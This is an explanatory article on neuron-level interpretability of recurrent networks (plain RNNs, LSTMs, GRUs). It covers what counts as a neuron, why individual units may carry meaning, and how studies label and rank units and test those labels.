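# Interpreting recurrent neural networks neuron by neuron

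## Recurrent networks and what a neuron is in them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, such as the characters of a text, the readings of a sensor or the frames of a video, one element at a time. It carries a memory between steps as a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it recomputes at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can handle sequences of any length. Information from early in a sequence can affect later steps only through the hidden state.

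Jeffrey Elman published the classic simple recurrent network in 1990. It was hard to train to connect inputs that were far apart, because the error signal sent back through time during training tends to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997 to address the shrinking, and Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues proposed the gated recurrent unit (GRU) in 2014 as a simpler alternative. In the mid-2010s, large translation and speech recognition services used LSTMs. Transformers, which use the whole text directly instead of keeping a running summary, have since replaced them in most language work.

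Recurrent networks are still used, mostly where a fairly small model has to track something over time. In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, a network of 160 units learns several physical and chaotic systems one after another. Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on laboratory tasks and treat them as models of the brain, and robotics researchers use them as controllers. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023), for example, covers recurrent networks in its method for combining the control policies of several robots. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) studies two newer recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV, which predict text about as well as transformers of the same size. Their memory can take a less familiar shape (RWKV keeps a vector in version 4 and a matrix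 in version 5), and a neuron is easier to define in the three older designs.

A trained network consists of unlabelled numbers. If it predicts the next character of a novel well, it has presumably learned something about quotation marks and sentence length, and we would like to know where that knowledge is stored. The simplest hypothesis is that it is stored in individual neurons, which we could then interpret one by one. How plausible this is depends partly on the network's equations.

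### The plain RNN

The plain network has a single update rule:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + R\,h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, a vector of $n$ numbers. The matrix $W$ holds the input weights, the $n \times n$ matrix $R$ holds the recurrent weights, and $b$ is a vector of constants (the bias). Tanh maps each of the $n$ results separately to a value between −1 and 1. Another matrix, $V$, turns $h_t$ into the output.

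Suppose the network is reading text and the next character is a comma. A comma is usually encoded as a vector with a 1 in the comma's position and 0 everywhere else, so $W x_t$ is the comma's column of $W$, which adds a fixed positive or negative amount to each unit's input. The term $R\,h_{t-1}$ adds the input from the units' previous activations. Unit $j$ receives $R_{jk}$ times the previous activation of unit $k$, summed over all $k$, so row $j$ of $R$ contains the weights into unit $j$ and column $j$ contains the weights out of it. The network then adds the bias and applies tanh to get the new hidden state. Nothing from the old state carries over by default, so a unit holds a value for long only if the recurrent weights regenerate it at each step.

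### The LSTM

An LSTM adds a second memory vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control access to it. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1, one for each unit. Where the plain network forms one weighted sum for each unit, an LSTM forms four, each with its own weights. In close to the notation of Cahuantzi, Chen and Güttel (2021), in *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences*, the sums are

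$$s_k = W_k x_t + R_k h_{t-1} + b_k, \qquad k \in \{i, f, o, g\}$$

and the step starts with:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(s_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(s_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(s_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(s_g)
\end{aligned}
$$

These values update the cell state,

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

and the new cell state gives the hidden state:

$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The network first computes the input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$, the output gate $o_t$ and the candidate content $g_t$. It then multiplies the old cell state by the forget gate and adds the product of the candidate and the input gate. Finally, it squashes the new cell state and multiplies the result by the output gate to get the hidden state.

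Suppose a unit has a stored value of 2, a forget gate of 0.95, an input gate of 0.1, a candidate of 0.5 and an output gate of 0.2. Its new stored value is 0.95 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95, so the unit has kept nearly all of what it stored. Its hidden activation is 0.2 × tanh(1.95), or about 0.19, so very little of the stored value reaches the rest of the network.

The cell state can hold information for many steps because it changes by scaling and addition, without passing through a weight matrix. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015), an early study of single LSTM cells, explains that training signals can flow back through the additions undisturbed until a forget gate cuts them off. Small differences in the forget gate greatly affect how much of a stored value remains. With the gate fixed at 0.9, less than a thirty-thousandth is left after 100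 steps, compared with 37% at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999.

### The GRU

A GRU goes back to one memory vector and makes do with two gates, update ($u_t$) and reset ($r_t$). Each gate has its own weighted sum, $s_u$ or $s_r$, of the same form as in the LSTM:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t &= \sigma(s_u)\\
r_t &= \sigma(s_r)\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + R_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)\\
h_t &= u_t \odot \tilde h_t + (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}
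\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate decides how much of each unit's old value goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. The update gate then slides each unit from its old value towards the candidate: at $u = 0$ the unit keeps what it had, at $u = 1$ it takes the new value entirely. (Some software swaps the two roles, so that a high value means "keep". Anyone reading gate values should check which version they have.)

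The designs differ in how many matrices multiply the previous hidden state. Each matrix is $n \times n$, where $n$ is the number of hidden units. The largest one-layer LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained had 512 units, so each of these matrices had 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights.

| Design | Memory passed on | Recurrent matrices | Recurrent weights at 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | $h$ | 1 | 262,144 |
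| GRU | $h$ | 3 | 786,432 |
| LSTM | $h$ and $c$ | 4 | 1,048,576 |

That LSTM had about 1.3 million parameters, so the recurrent matrices held roughly four fifths of them. An LSTM also has four different weights from any unit to any other, one into each gate and one into the candidate, which complicates drawing the connections as a graph.

### Three things to call a neuron

In a plain RNN, neuron $j$ is the $j$-th coordinate of the hidden state. This definition also works for a GRU. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) likewise call each dimension of the vector representation in language and translation models a neuron.

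In an LSTM, "neuron" can mean a coordinate of either the cell state $c$ or the hidden state $h$. The cell state is what the unit stores, and the hidden state is what it currently passes on to the other units and to the output. The two values can differ widely, as in the worked example, where the cell-state coordinate was 1.95 and the hidden-state coordinate was 0.19. Karpathy and colleagues read their cells as $\tanh(c)$, the stored value before the output gate can shrink it. Someone who recorded only $h$ from the same network could miss a unit that stores information for later but passes on little of it now.

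Gate values are a third possibility for what to count as a neuron. Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often individual gates were nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). A gate value describes how a unit is handling its content at that moment, rather than what that content is.

It still makes sense to count the gate, cell-state and output values at one index as parts of one unit. An LSTM layer of $N$ units has $N$ coordinates in every gate, in the cell state and in the output, so an index $j$ picks one from each (*Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information*, 2026). *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) explains that renumbering the units without changing what the network computes requires applying the same reordering to the rows of all the input matrices, the rows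 and columns of all four recurrent matrices, the biases, and the columns of whatever reads the layer. A cell coordinate therefore can't be moved without its gates. The matching rule holds for the plain RNN (*Universal Neural Functionals*, 2024) and for the GRU's three recurrent matrices (*Federated Learning of Models Pre-Trained on Different Features with Consensus Graphs*, 2023). Because units can be renumbered this way, a unit's number means nothing outside its own network, and unit 212 in one training run has no special relation to unit 212 in the next.

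The word "cell" also has more than one meaning. Karpathy and colleagues use it for a single coordinate, while Cahuantzi and colleagues use "LSTM cell" for the whole block of equations.

### Why a single coordinate might mean anything

It is not obvious that individual coordinates are worth interpreting. Suppose we remove the tanh from the plain RNN, choose any invertible matrix $Q$, such as a rotation, and define a new hidden state $h' = Qh$. If we also replace $R$ by $QRQ^{-1}$, $W$ by $QW$, $b$ by $Qb$ and the output matrix $V$ by $VQ^{-1}$, the outputs are identical on every input, but each coordinate of $h'$ is a linear combination of the old ones. In such a network, no set of combinations has a better claim than another to be "the neurons", so a list of what each coordinate does would describe an arbitrary choice of basis.

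The tanh removes this freedom, because rotating and then applying the tanh generally gives a different result from applying the tanh and then rotating. For example, if two units have inputs (2, 0) and the rotation is 45 degrees, applying the tanh first gives (0.96, 0), which rotates to (0.68, 0.68). Rotating first gives (1.41, 1.41), which the tanh maps to (0.89, 0.89).

Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag turned this into a theorem in the early 1990s. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* covers continuous-time networks with a suitable odd nonlinearity such as tanh. It proves that, outside exceptional cases, two such networks with the same input-output behaviour have the same weights up to renumbering the units and flipping signs. This leaves a finite number of equivalent descriptions instead of infinitely many. A short companion paper, *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*,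 covers networks that run in discrete steps. Its conditions are fairly mild: every unit gets some direct input, no two units have the same input weights up to sign, and any two starting states can be told apart from the outputs. The networks in both papers have no bias terms.

How much freedom remains depends on the activation function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that the identity function allows any invertible matrix, the sigmoid allows only a reordering of the units, and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) allows a reordering plus a positive rescaling of each unit.

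Gating supports the same conclusion. A forget gate multiplies each coordinate of the cell state by its own number, and after a rotation that operation would no longer be a coordinate-by-coordinate product unless all the gate values were equal. Flipping a unit's sign, however, leaves an LSTM's output unchanged if one negates the unit's candidate and every weight that reads the unit. A unit that goes positive inside quotation marks could therefore just as well have gone negative, so the choice of sign is arbitrary. Gate values don't have this ambiguity, because a gate at 0 is always shut.

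The coordinates form what *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles them out, which makes training somewhat more likely to line up meaningful quantities with them. Godfrey and colleagues found evidence for this in image networks. They rotated the representation and counted how many units still matched a human concept. The count fell in a layer with an activation function but not in layers without one.

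This incentive doesn't guarantee that features will line up with individual units, and *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that they often don't. Apart from the squashing and the gating, the equations consist of matrix products, and a matrix can read a blend of fifty units as easily as it reads one. The network can therefore use a distributed code, in which information lies in a pattern over many units. The choice of activation function also affects how many units specialise. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla compared two tasks in networks trained on eleven. Under softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with only 30% under tanh.

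The uniqueness theorem also concerns behaviour on all possible inputs, but real tasks use only a small part of them. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, trained 72-unit tanh networks to store a short sequence and replay it. In one network, deleting a block of couplings from the recurrent matrix left replay accuracy at 1.00, while deleting a different block cut it to about 0.64. Quite different recurrent matrices can evidently behave the same on the inputs a task uses, even when no exact symmetry connects them.

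### What it takes to put a label on a unit

A neuron-level map is a table that labels some or all of a network's units with the information or function each is thought to carry. One row might pair unit 212 with "inside a quotation". That label could be based on three different kinds of evidence.

The weakest evidence is a correlation, where the unit's activation tends to be higher inside quotations than outside. Finding one takes only recorded activations and labelled text, but it can easily mislead. If quotations in the novel mostly come early in a paragraph, a unit that tracks position in the paragraph will look like a quotation unit.

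To test decodability, one trains a probe, a simple classifier, on the activation of the unit (or of a few units together) and checks whether it can tell inside from outside on fresh text. A good score shows that the activation contains the information, but not whether any later part of the network uses it. The paragraph-position unit might pass this test as well.

When people say that a unit "does" something, most mean that the network uses it. Testing this requires an intervention, in which one sets the unit to zero or another value and watches the output. If the network stops closing quotation marks but still closes brackets, that is some evidence for calling the unit a quotation unit. If removing the unit damages every prediction, the unit is important, but the result doesn't link it to quotations in particular. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates the philosopher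 Harding's criterion, which requires more than that the unit be needed: the system must use the information the activations carry about the property to perform its task.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, put correlation and decodability at the same level of evidence, since both come from observing the network without changing it. Interventions are one level higher, but even they support claims only about the conditions tested. A successful ablation does not show that the ablated unit is the only mechanism, or that the effect would hold on other text.

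How well a property can be decoded from a neuron may be no better a guide to whether the model uses that neuron for the property than a raw correlation is. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) provides some evidence for this from a transformer, multilingual BERT. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in each layer for grammatical properties such as number and gender. Two of the rankings came from probes, and a third, simpler one compared each neuron's average activation across the values of the property. The simpler ranking did not excel at picking neurons for a probe to decode from, but it was better than the other two at finding neurons whose alteration changed the model's predictions about that property.

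## Reading a unit from what it responds to

The oldest way to label a unit is to record its activation at every step as the trained network processes text or a signal, then compare the stretches where activation is high with those where it is low. Researchers use this comparison to propose a description, such as "inside a quotation", and then test the description on different text.

Researchers usually display a unit's recorded activations in one of two ways. Colouring a passage character by character shows when the unit switches on and off, but is practical for only a few pages. Listing the inputs with the highest activations covers far more text but omits everything else. In a recurrent network, the list can also mislead, because a unit may hold a value it took on many steps earlier, in which case the character at the peak is not the one that caused it. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine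 Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018), a survey, describes hidden units in a word-level model that carry their activation over to later words.

### The cells in War and Peace and the Linux kernel

Most later work builds on the 2015 paper by Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei. They trained networks to predict the next character of two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and source code from the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They then coloured passages by the stored value of one LSTM cell at a time. Some cells showed a clear pattern. One started each line high and fell slowly with every character until the line break, so its value gave a rough position in the line. Another was on inside quotation marks and off outside them. In the kernel code, some cells switched on inside comments or inside the condition of an "if" statement, and one grew stronger as the code became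 more deeply nested. The training data contained no labels for any of these features.

The quotation cell also stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Training could not have directly produced this, because Karpathy and colleagues passed error signals back through at most 100 characters. They suggest that such cells form on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells were readable, which would be roughly 26 in a layer of 512. This is more an impression than a measurement, because one person judged which coloured passages made sense, without a score. The estimate could be too low if some cells track something nobody thought to look for, or too high if some look meaningful only in the passages someone happened to read.

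Karpathy also coloured text from a model trained on Wikipedia, this time by the hidden state rather than the stored value. One unit was active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but it came on only after the second bracket. Another changed steadily from one end of the link to the other, and a third dropped sharply after the first "w" of "www". The order of events in the coloured text shows something that a list of top inputs can't, which is that the first unit ignores a single bracket and so doesn't simply respond to square brackets. Karpathy guessed that some other unit must count the brackets, and warned that conclusions like these were loose because so much of the hidden state is distributed.

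The 2015 paper also presents evidence from the LSTM's predictions. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from a window of about 20. The LSTM was clearly better at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, too far apart for the 20-gram model's window. For closing braces in kernel code, they grouped cases by the distance back to the opening brace. The LSTM was only slightly better at distances within 20 characters. Its advantage grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

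So the network does keep track of line position and open braces over long stretches, and something in its state must carry that information. This makes the line-position cell more believable than a coloured passage alone would. But the comparison concerns the whole network, and the result would have been the same if the visible cell were a by-product and twenty less tidy cells did the tracking.

### What the gates add

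Karpathy and colleagues also plotted the fraction of time each unit's gates spent nearly shut ("left-saturated") and nearly open ("right-saturated") over a long run of text. Nobody has to pick a passage for these plots, so they avoid much of the cherry-picking that is possible with coloured text.

Many forget gates were right-saturated (close to 1) most of the time, so their cells held on to values for long periods. No forget gate was consistently shut, so no cell recomputed its content from scratch at every step. No output gate was permanently open or shut. In the second and third layers, the gates spent much of their time near 0 or 1. First-layer gates were far more often in between, which Karpathy and colleagues reported in all their models but could not explain. In their GRU, the first layer's reset gates were almost never fully open and its update gates were rarely shut, so that layer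 made little use of its previous state.

These figures can count against a label, though they don't show what a unit stores. Suppose someone claims that a cell remembers an opening quotation mark for 200 characters, but its forget gate stays around 0.9. Almost none of the original value would survive that long, so either the label is wrong or the network keeps rewriting the value from elsewhere, in which case that cell alone doesn't hold the memory.

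### Averages instead of chosen passages

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to take the choosing of examples out of the method altogether. Their tool, RNNVis, explains a unit by how much each word changes it on average. For a word $w$ that occurs $N_w$ times in a text, the estimated expected response of unit $i$ is

$$\hat s_i(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{t\,:\,x_t = w}\left(h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}\right)$$

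The sum runs over every step at which the word appears. If "buy" occurs three times and raises the unit by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the unit's expected response to it is 0.4. For an LSTM, RNNVis uses changes in the cell state by default, because the cell state holds the long-term memory. RNNVis then explains the unit by listing the $m$ words with the largest expected responses in absolute value, where the user chooses $m$.

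There is a reason for using changes and not the activations themselves. A network that starts from a hidden state of zero ends with a hidden state equal to the sum of all the changes along the way:

$$v_k^\top h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_k^\top \left(h_t - h_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $v_k$ holds the output weights for class $k$, so the left-hand side is the score of that class before the scores become probabilities (omitting any constant). The score splits exactly into one contribution per word. Averaging a word's contributions over its occurrences then loses information, because how far the word moves the unit depends on the network's state when the word arrives.

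Ming and colleagues examined an LSTM with 200 cells per layer on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Cells 48 and 123 of its last layer both responded strongly to verbs like "buy" and "sell", one by rising and the other by falling. In a larger LSTM, with 600 cells per layer, "he" and "she" changed the layer's cells in similar ways, while "for" changed them very differently. A plain RNN of the same size changed its state much more at each word than the LSTM did, which is consistent with the LSTM's better memory.

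The display also helped with a practical problem. Ming and colleagues trained a 50-unit GRU to sort 20,000 Yelp reviews into positive and negative, and noticed that obvious words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the negative side of the picture. The training set turned out to contain about three positive reviews for each negative one. After they balanced it, accuracy on the test set went from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared. (RNNVis draws units and words in groups, so this was a finding about the layer more than about any one unit.)

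An average response can miss what a unit tracks, even for the most famous unit in this literature, the quotation unit. Suppose a text uses the same character to open and close quotations. If an ideal quotation unit rises by, for example, 0.9 at the opening mark and falls by 0.9 at the closing one, its expected response to the mark is zero. RNNVis would then rank the quotation mark at the bottom of the list for the unit that tracks it. The formula works best when a word pushes a unit the same way each time, and worst for units that toggle. Ming and colleagues also found that responses depend on context. Their GRU reacted more negatively to "though" in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its halves swapped. Rare words are a smaller problem. An average over two or three occurrences is noisy, and noisy averages tend to end up in a list of the largest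 values.

The more basic problem is that, in the networks Ming and colleagues studied, each word changed almost every unit and a unit could respond strongly to many words. Showing only the top ten words makes such a unit look more specialised than it is.

### Brain signals, metals and news

Researchers still read units this way, and some of the newer work is on data that nobody could read like a page of text.

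*Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Oliva, Changoluisa and colleagues, 2026) used a plain RNN with 50 units to classify brain recordings. The P300 is a rise in voltage that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees the item they are waiting for. Eight people watched six images, one of which was their target, flash in random order while 32 electrodes recorded from the scalp. The network processed the second of signal after each flash in 32 steps, then used its last hidden state to classify the flash as target or non-target.

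For every unit and every step, Oliva and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between the mean activation over all target windows and the mean over all non-target windows. In the network they show, trained on one person's data, this difference was largest at the final step, as expected, since the network gives its answer there. It was also raised between 250 and 375 milliseconds and between 500 and 687.5 milliseconds. The units evidently distinguished targets well before the end, and some of that information might fade before the final step. Adding an output layer that combines the network's outputs from all 32 steps increased balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on targets and non-targets) from 0.71 to 0.80, averaged over all eight people.

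That is a success for reading activations, since it pointed to a change that worked, but it supports a claim about time. The new layer pools all the units' outputs, so the gain doesn't show whether any single unit deserves the label "target detector". The timing is also confounded. A new image came every 400 milliseconds, so each one-second window also contains the response to the next image. The added layer gave large weights to a late stretch, from about 750 to 900 milliseconds, and Oliva and colleagues suggest that the network may be detecting a response to the following image there, which would be a sign that the current one was not the target.

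In *Non-Linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction*, Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027) use a two-layer LSTM with a 64-unit hidden state to predict the average stress in a metal plate with a hole as the plate is stretched and sheared. Metal that has deformed permanently responds differently afterwards, so the network has to remember the loading history. They simulated 10,000 random loading paths, each with four straight segments of 25 steps, and drew a heatmap of all 64 units averaged over the 3,000 test paths. Some units stayed active throughout, and others responded briefly when the loading changed direction. Guevara Garban and colleagues suggest that the units divide into "memory" neurons, which would hold the accumulated permanent deformation, and "event" neurons.

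The averaging makes the first label hard to judge. The target strains were random and centred on zero, so averaging over thousands of paths largely cancels a unit's response to any particular load. The step number and the turning points at steps 25, 50 and 75 remain, because all the paths share them. A unit with a constant offset would also look persistent. Accumulated permanent deformation never decreases, and it stays constant while the metal responds elastically. The simulator computes this quantity, so one could compare each unit with it path by path. Guevara Garban and colleagues acknowledge that most of the units do not behave like it, and conclude that the LSTM holds some mixture they have not characterised. They also ran the network on one new path of eight segments, and the heatmap again showed a clear transition at every turn, which is decent evidence for the "event" label.

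The heatmap's 64 rows are also far from independent. Two weighted combinations of all the units captured about 88% of the variance in the hidden states.

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, went furthest towards automatic labelling, but they labelled the 64 neurons of the classifier's final dense layer, a non-recurrent layer that comes after the LSTM. Their results therefore concern how the classifier uses the LSTM's output, not the recurrent units.

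The network sorts news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology, with about 90% accuracy. For each neuron, Das and colleagues collected the test items that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to 20% or less. They extracted the words typical of the first set, removed those also common in the second, and matched the rest to noun concepts in the dictionary database WordNet, which produced labels such as "software, code, internet". Eleven neurons never fired or yielded no usable nouns, which left 53 neurons.

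To check each neuron's label, GPT-4 wrote 20 target sentences containing the neuron's concepts and 20 sentences without them. The first round used half of these sentences and confirmed a label if at least 80% of the target sentences strongly activated the neuron. The paper's text gives 31 confirmed neurons, though its appendix lists 32. In a second round on the remaining sentences, 25 passed again, and 23 of those had significantly higher activation on target sentences in a rank test.

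Testing on fresh sentences is better practice than most of this literature follows. Still, seven of the 25 surviving neurons have the same label, some ordering of Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip. The simplest explanation is that they respond to world news in general, and that Iraq and Gaza dominated world news when the articles were written, in the mid-2000s. Such neurons would easily pass the test, because it did not require sentences about other world news, such as an election in Peru, which would distinguish a neuron that responds to world news from one that responds only to Iraq and Gaza.

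### Descriptions that fit only the examples

The Iraq neurons show that a description can fit every example one looked at and still be wrong. The clearest demonstration of this comes from BERT, a transformer language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) listed the sentences that most activated one neuron in the model's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences suggested that the neuron encoded something about song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron in the same unmodified model had nothing to do with song titles. A collection of books suggested a third reading, and each list looked convincing on its own.

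That argument does not depend on the transformer design. The top of any list is limited to the examples in the dataset that lie furthest along the unit's direction, and a single novel or code base has a narrow range of them. Karpathy's quotation cell may well respond to quotations in *War and Peace* and to something broader in other text.

Automating the descriptions does not remove the problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, another transformer, by checking whether each neuron activated on all the texts that fit its explanation and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates.

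### What a good test of a description requires

Scores for descriptions of units can be judged fairly precisely, and many common ones turn out to be poor. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a description as a prediction that marks the inputs on which the unit should be active. A score then compares these marks with the recorded activations. They put 18 scores in this form and ran two sanity checks on each. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of a correct description's marks, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many random wrong marks as there are right ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests.

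A made-up example shows what goes wrong. A text has 1,000 characters, 100 of them inside quotations, and a unit's activation is 1 on exactly those 100 and 0 elsewhere. In the table, recall is the share of the unit's active characters that the description covers, and precision is the share of covered characters on which the unit is active. The mean difference is the average activation on covered characters minus the average on the rest. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of characters that are both covered and active, divided by the number that are covered, active or both.

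| Description | Characters covered | Recall | Precision | Mean difference | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of a quotation | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Inside a quotation | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In a sentence with a quotation | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall is the same for the correct description as for the one that is twice too broad. The description that is too narrow has the same precision as the correct one and nearly the same mean difference. The gap in mean difference shrinks as the unit's activity becomes rarer.

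Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern on real neurons in image and language networks. Recall never fell when they added wrong marks, and the mean difference fell for only about 60% of neurons when they removed correct ones. To pass a check, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons. Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. On neurons with known functions, correlation was also the best of all the scores at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones. Most of the failures come from units that are rarely active, as quite a few of the interesting units in a text model probably are.

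Checking a description against a unit's top activations measures only recall, so descriptions that are far too broad will pass. Das and colleagues confirmed their labels using the share of concept sentences that activate a neuron. In these terms, that share is precision, which favours labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues raise the same concern about generated sentences, since a generator supplies examples of the concept but doesn't mark everywhere it occurs. Oliva and colleagues compared averages, which measures a mean difference. That is fine for finding when a network separates two classes, but it would be a weak basis for naming a unit.

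The choice of test inputs matters as much as the scoring formula. Correlation passed easily when the inputs were a random sample, but failed the extra-labels test when half of them were those that activated the unit most strongly. The original scores for the GPT-2 XL explanations used such a mixture, and Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the poor results that Huang and colleagues later found to this choice.

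For a recurrent unit, one would first fix the description, then use it to mark every character of some unseen text and correlate the marks with the unit's activation over the whole text, including stretches where the unit is quiet. The unseen text should come from other chapters or files, because neighbouring characters share the same quotation and are hardly separate tests. Ideally, it should also include a different kind of text, given what happened with BERT. Scoring a rival description, such as position in the paragraph, on the same characters also helps. None of this is difficult, but Karpathy and colleagues did not do it for their cells, nor did Guevara Garban and colleagues for their "memory" neurons.

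An explanation that passed these checks would still not show that the network uses the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues call their checks necessary but not sufficient, and the checks cover only which inputs activate a unit, not what the unit does to the output. Huang and colleagues also tested the output, by intervening on the GPT-2 XL neurons to see whether they carried the named concept to it. They found little or no causal effect for the most confident explanations. In recurrent networks, the best-supported labels belong to units that researchers went on to alter or remove, such as one for sentiment and a few for grammatical number.

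## Ranking units by the information they carry

Someone found Karpathy's quotation cell by looking at text coloured by the cell's activation, but most units in a layer are never inspected this way. A ranking scores every unit with the same formula for a chosen property and sorts the units by score. It also shows how quickly the scores drop from the top, which distinguishes a property with two high-scoring units and 500 near zero from one whose scores decline gradually across the whole layer.

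The score can be the unit's weight in a probe, its contribution to one of the network's output labels, or the amount of information that passes through it from input to output. A unit can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

### The weights of a probe

In 2018 Dalvi and colleagues ranked the units of LSTM translation and language models by how useful they were to a probe. They started with a set of words labeled with properties such as part of speech, and the activation of every unit at each word. In the translation model they used the encoder, which reads the source sentence. Each of its two layers reads the sentence in both directions, with 500 units per direction, for a total of 2,000.

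The probe is a linear classifier with a weight $\theta_{l,j}$ for every label $l$ and unit $j$. At word $i$ it multiplies each activation $z_{i,j}$ by its weight, adds up the products to get a score $a_{i,l}$ for each label, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$a_{i,l} = \sum_j \theta_{l,j}\, z_{i,j}, \qquad p_{i,l} = \frac{e^{a_{i,l}}}{\sum_m e^{a_{i,m}}}$$

Training minimises the error on the correct labels $c_i$ plus two penalties on the weights:

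$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log p_{i,c_i} + \lambda_1 \sum_{l,j} \lvert\theta_{l,j}\rvert + \lambda_2 \sum_{l,j} \theta_{l,j}^2$$

The $\lambda_1$ penalty adds up the absolute weights and pushes many of them to zero, which makes individual units stand out. The $\lambda_2$ penalty adds up the squared weights and is included to handle units that duplicate each other. Suppose two units are exact copies and the probe must place a total weight of 2 on them. The absolute penalty is 2 whether the probe uses one copy or both, so one of them could get no weight and drop out of the ranking. The squared penalty is 4 for a single weight of 2 but only 2 for two weights of 1, so it favours splitting the weight between them. Dalvi and colleagues set both $\lambda$s to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.0% to 93.4%.

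For a single label, the ranking sorts the units by absolute weight. For a set of labels, Dalvi and colleagues pooled the top-ranked units that made up a small share of each label's total absolute weight. They then raised the share step by step, adding new units to the end of the list.

They tested the ranking by keeping only its top or bottom units. In one version they set all the other activations to zero and reused the trained probe. In another they trained a new probe on the units they had kept. For English parts of speech, the accuracies in per cent were:

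| Units kept | Translation model, same probe | Translation model, new probe | Language model, same probe | Language model, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | | 92.9 | |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 | 72.4 | 89.4 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 | 24.7 | 79.2 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 | 18.4 | 62.4 |

With 200 of the translation model's 2,000 units, tagging accuracy was 89.1%, less than five points below the full set. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it appears, because a rule that ignores the network and gives each word its most frequent tag gets 91.6%, more than a new probe gets from even the top 20% of units. The evidence that a small set is sufficient is stronger in German, where the top 10% gave 91.4% against 89.3% for the rule, and in an English semantic tagging task, with 85.6% against 84.2%.

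A new probe reached 87.2% even on the 400 units that the ranking placed last. The ranking puts more useful units nearer the top, but it doesn't separate units that have the information from units that lack it.

The number of important units also varied a lot between properties. Dalvi and colleagues counted the highest-weighted units that together made up a quarter of a label's total weight. There were several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than ten for the end-of-sentence mark, and only a couple for the months of the year. Some of the top units were easy to interpret. One was strongly positive on present-tense verbs like "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense ones, and another rose steadily from the start of the sentence to its end. The ten words that most activated a "month" unit were nine months and "presidential".

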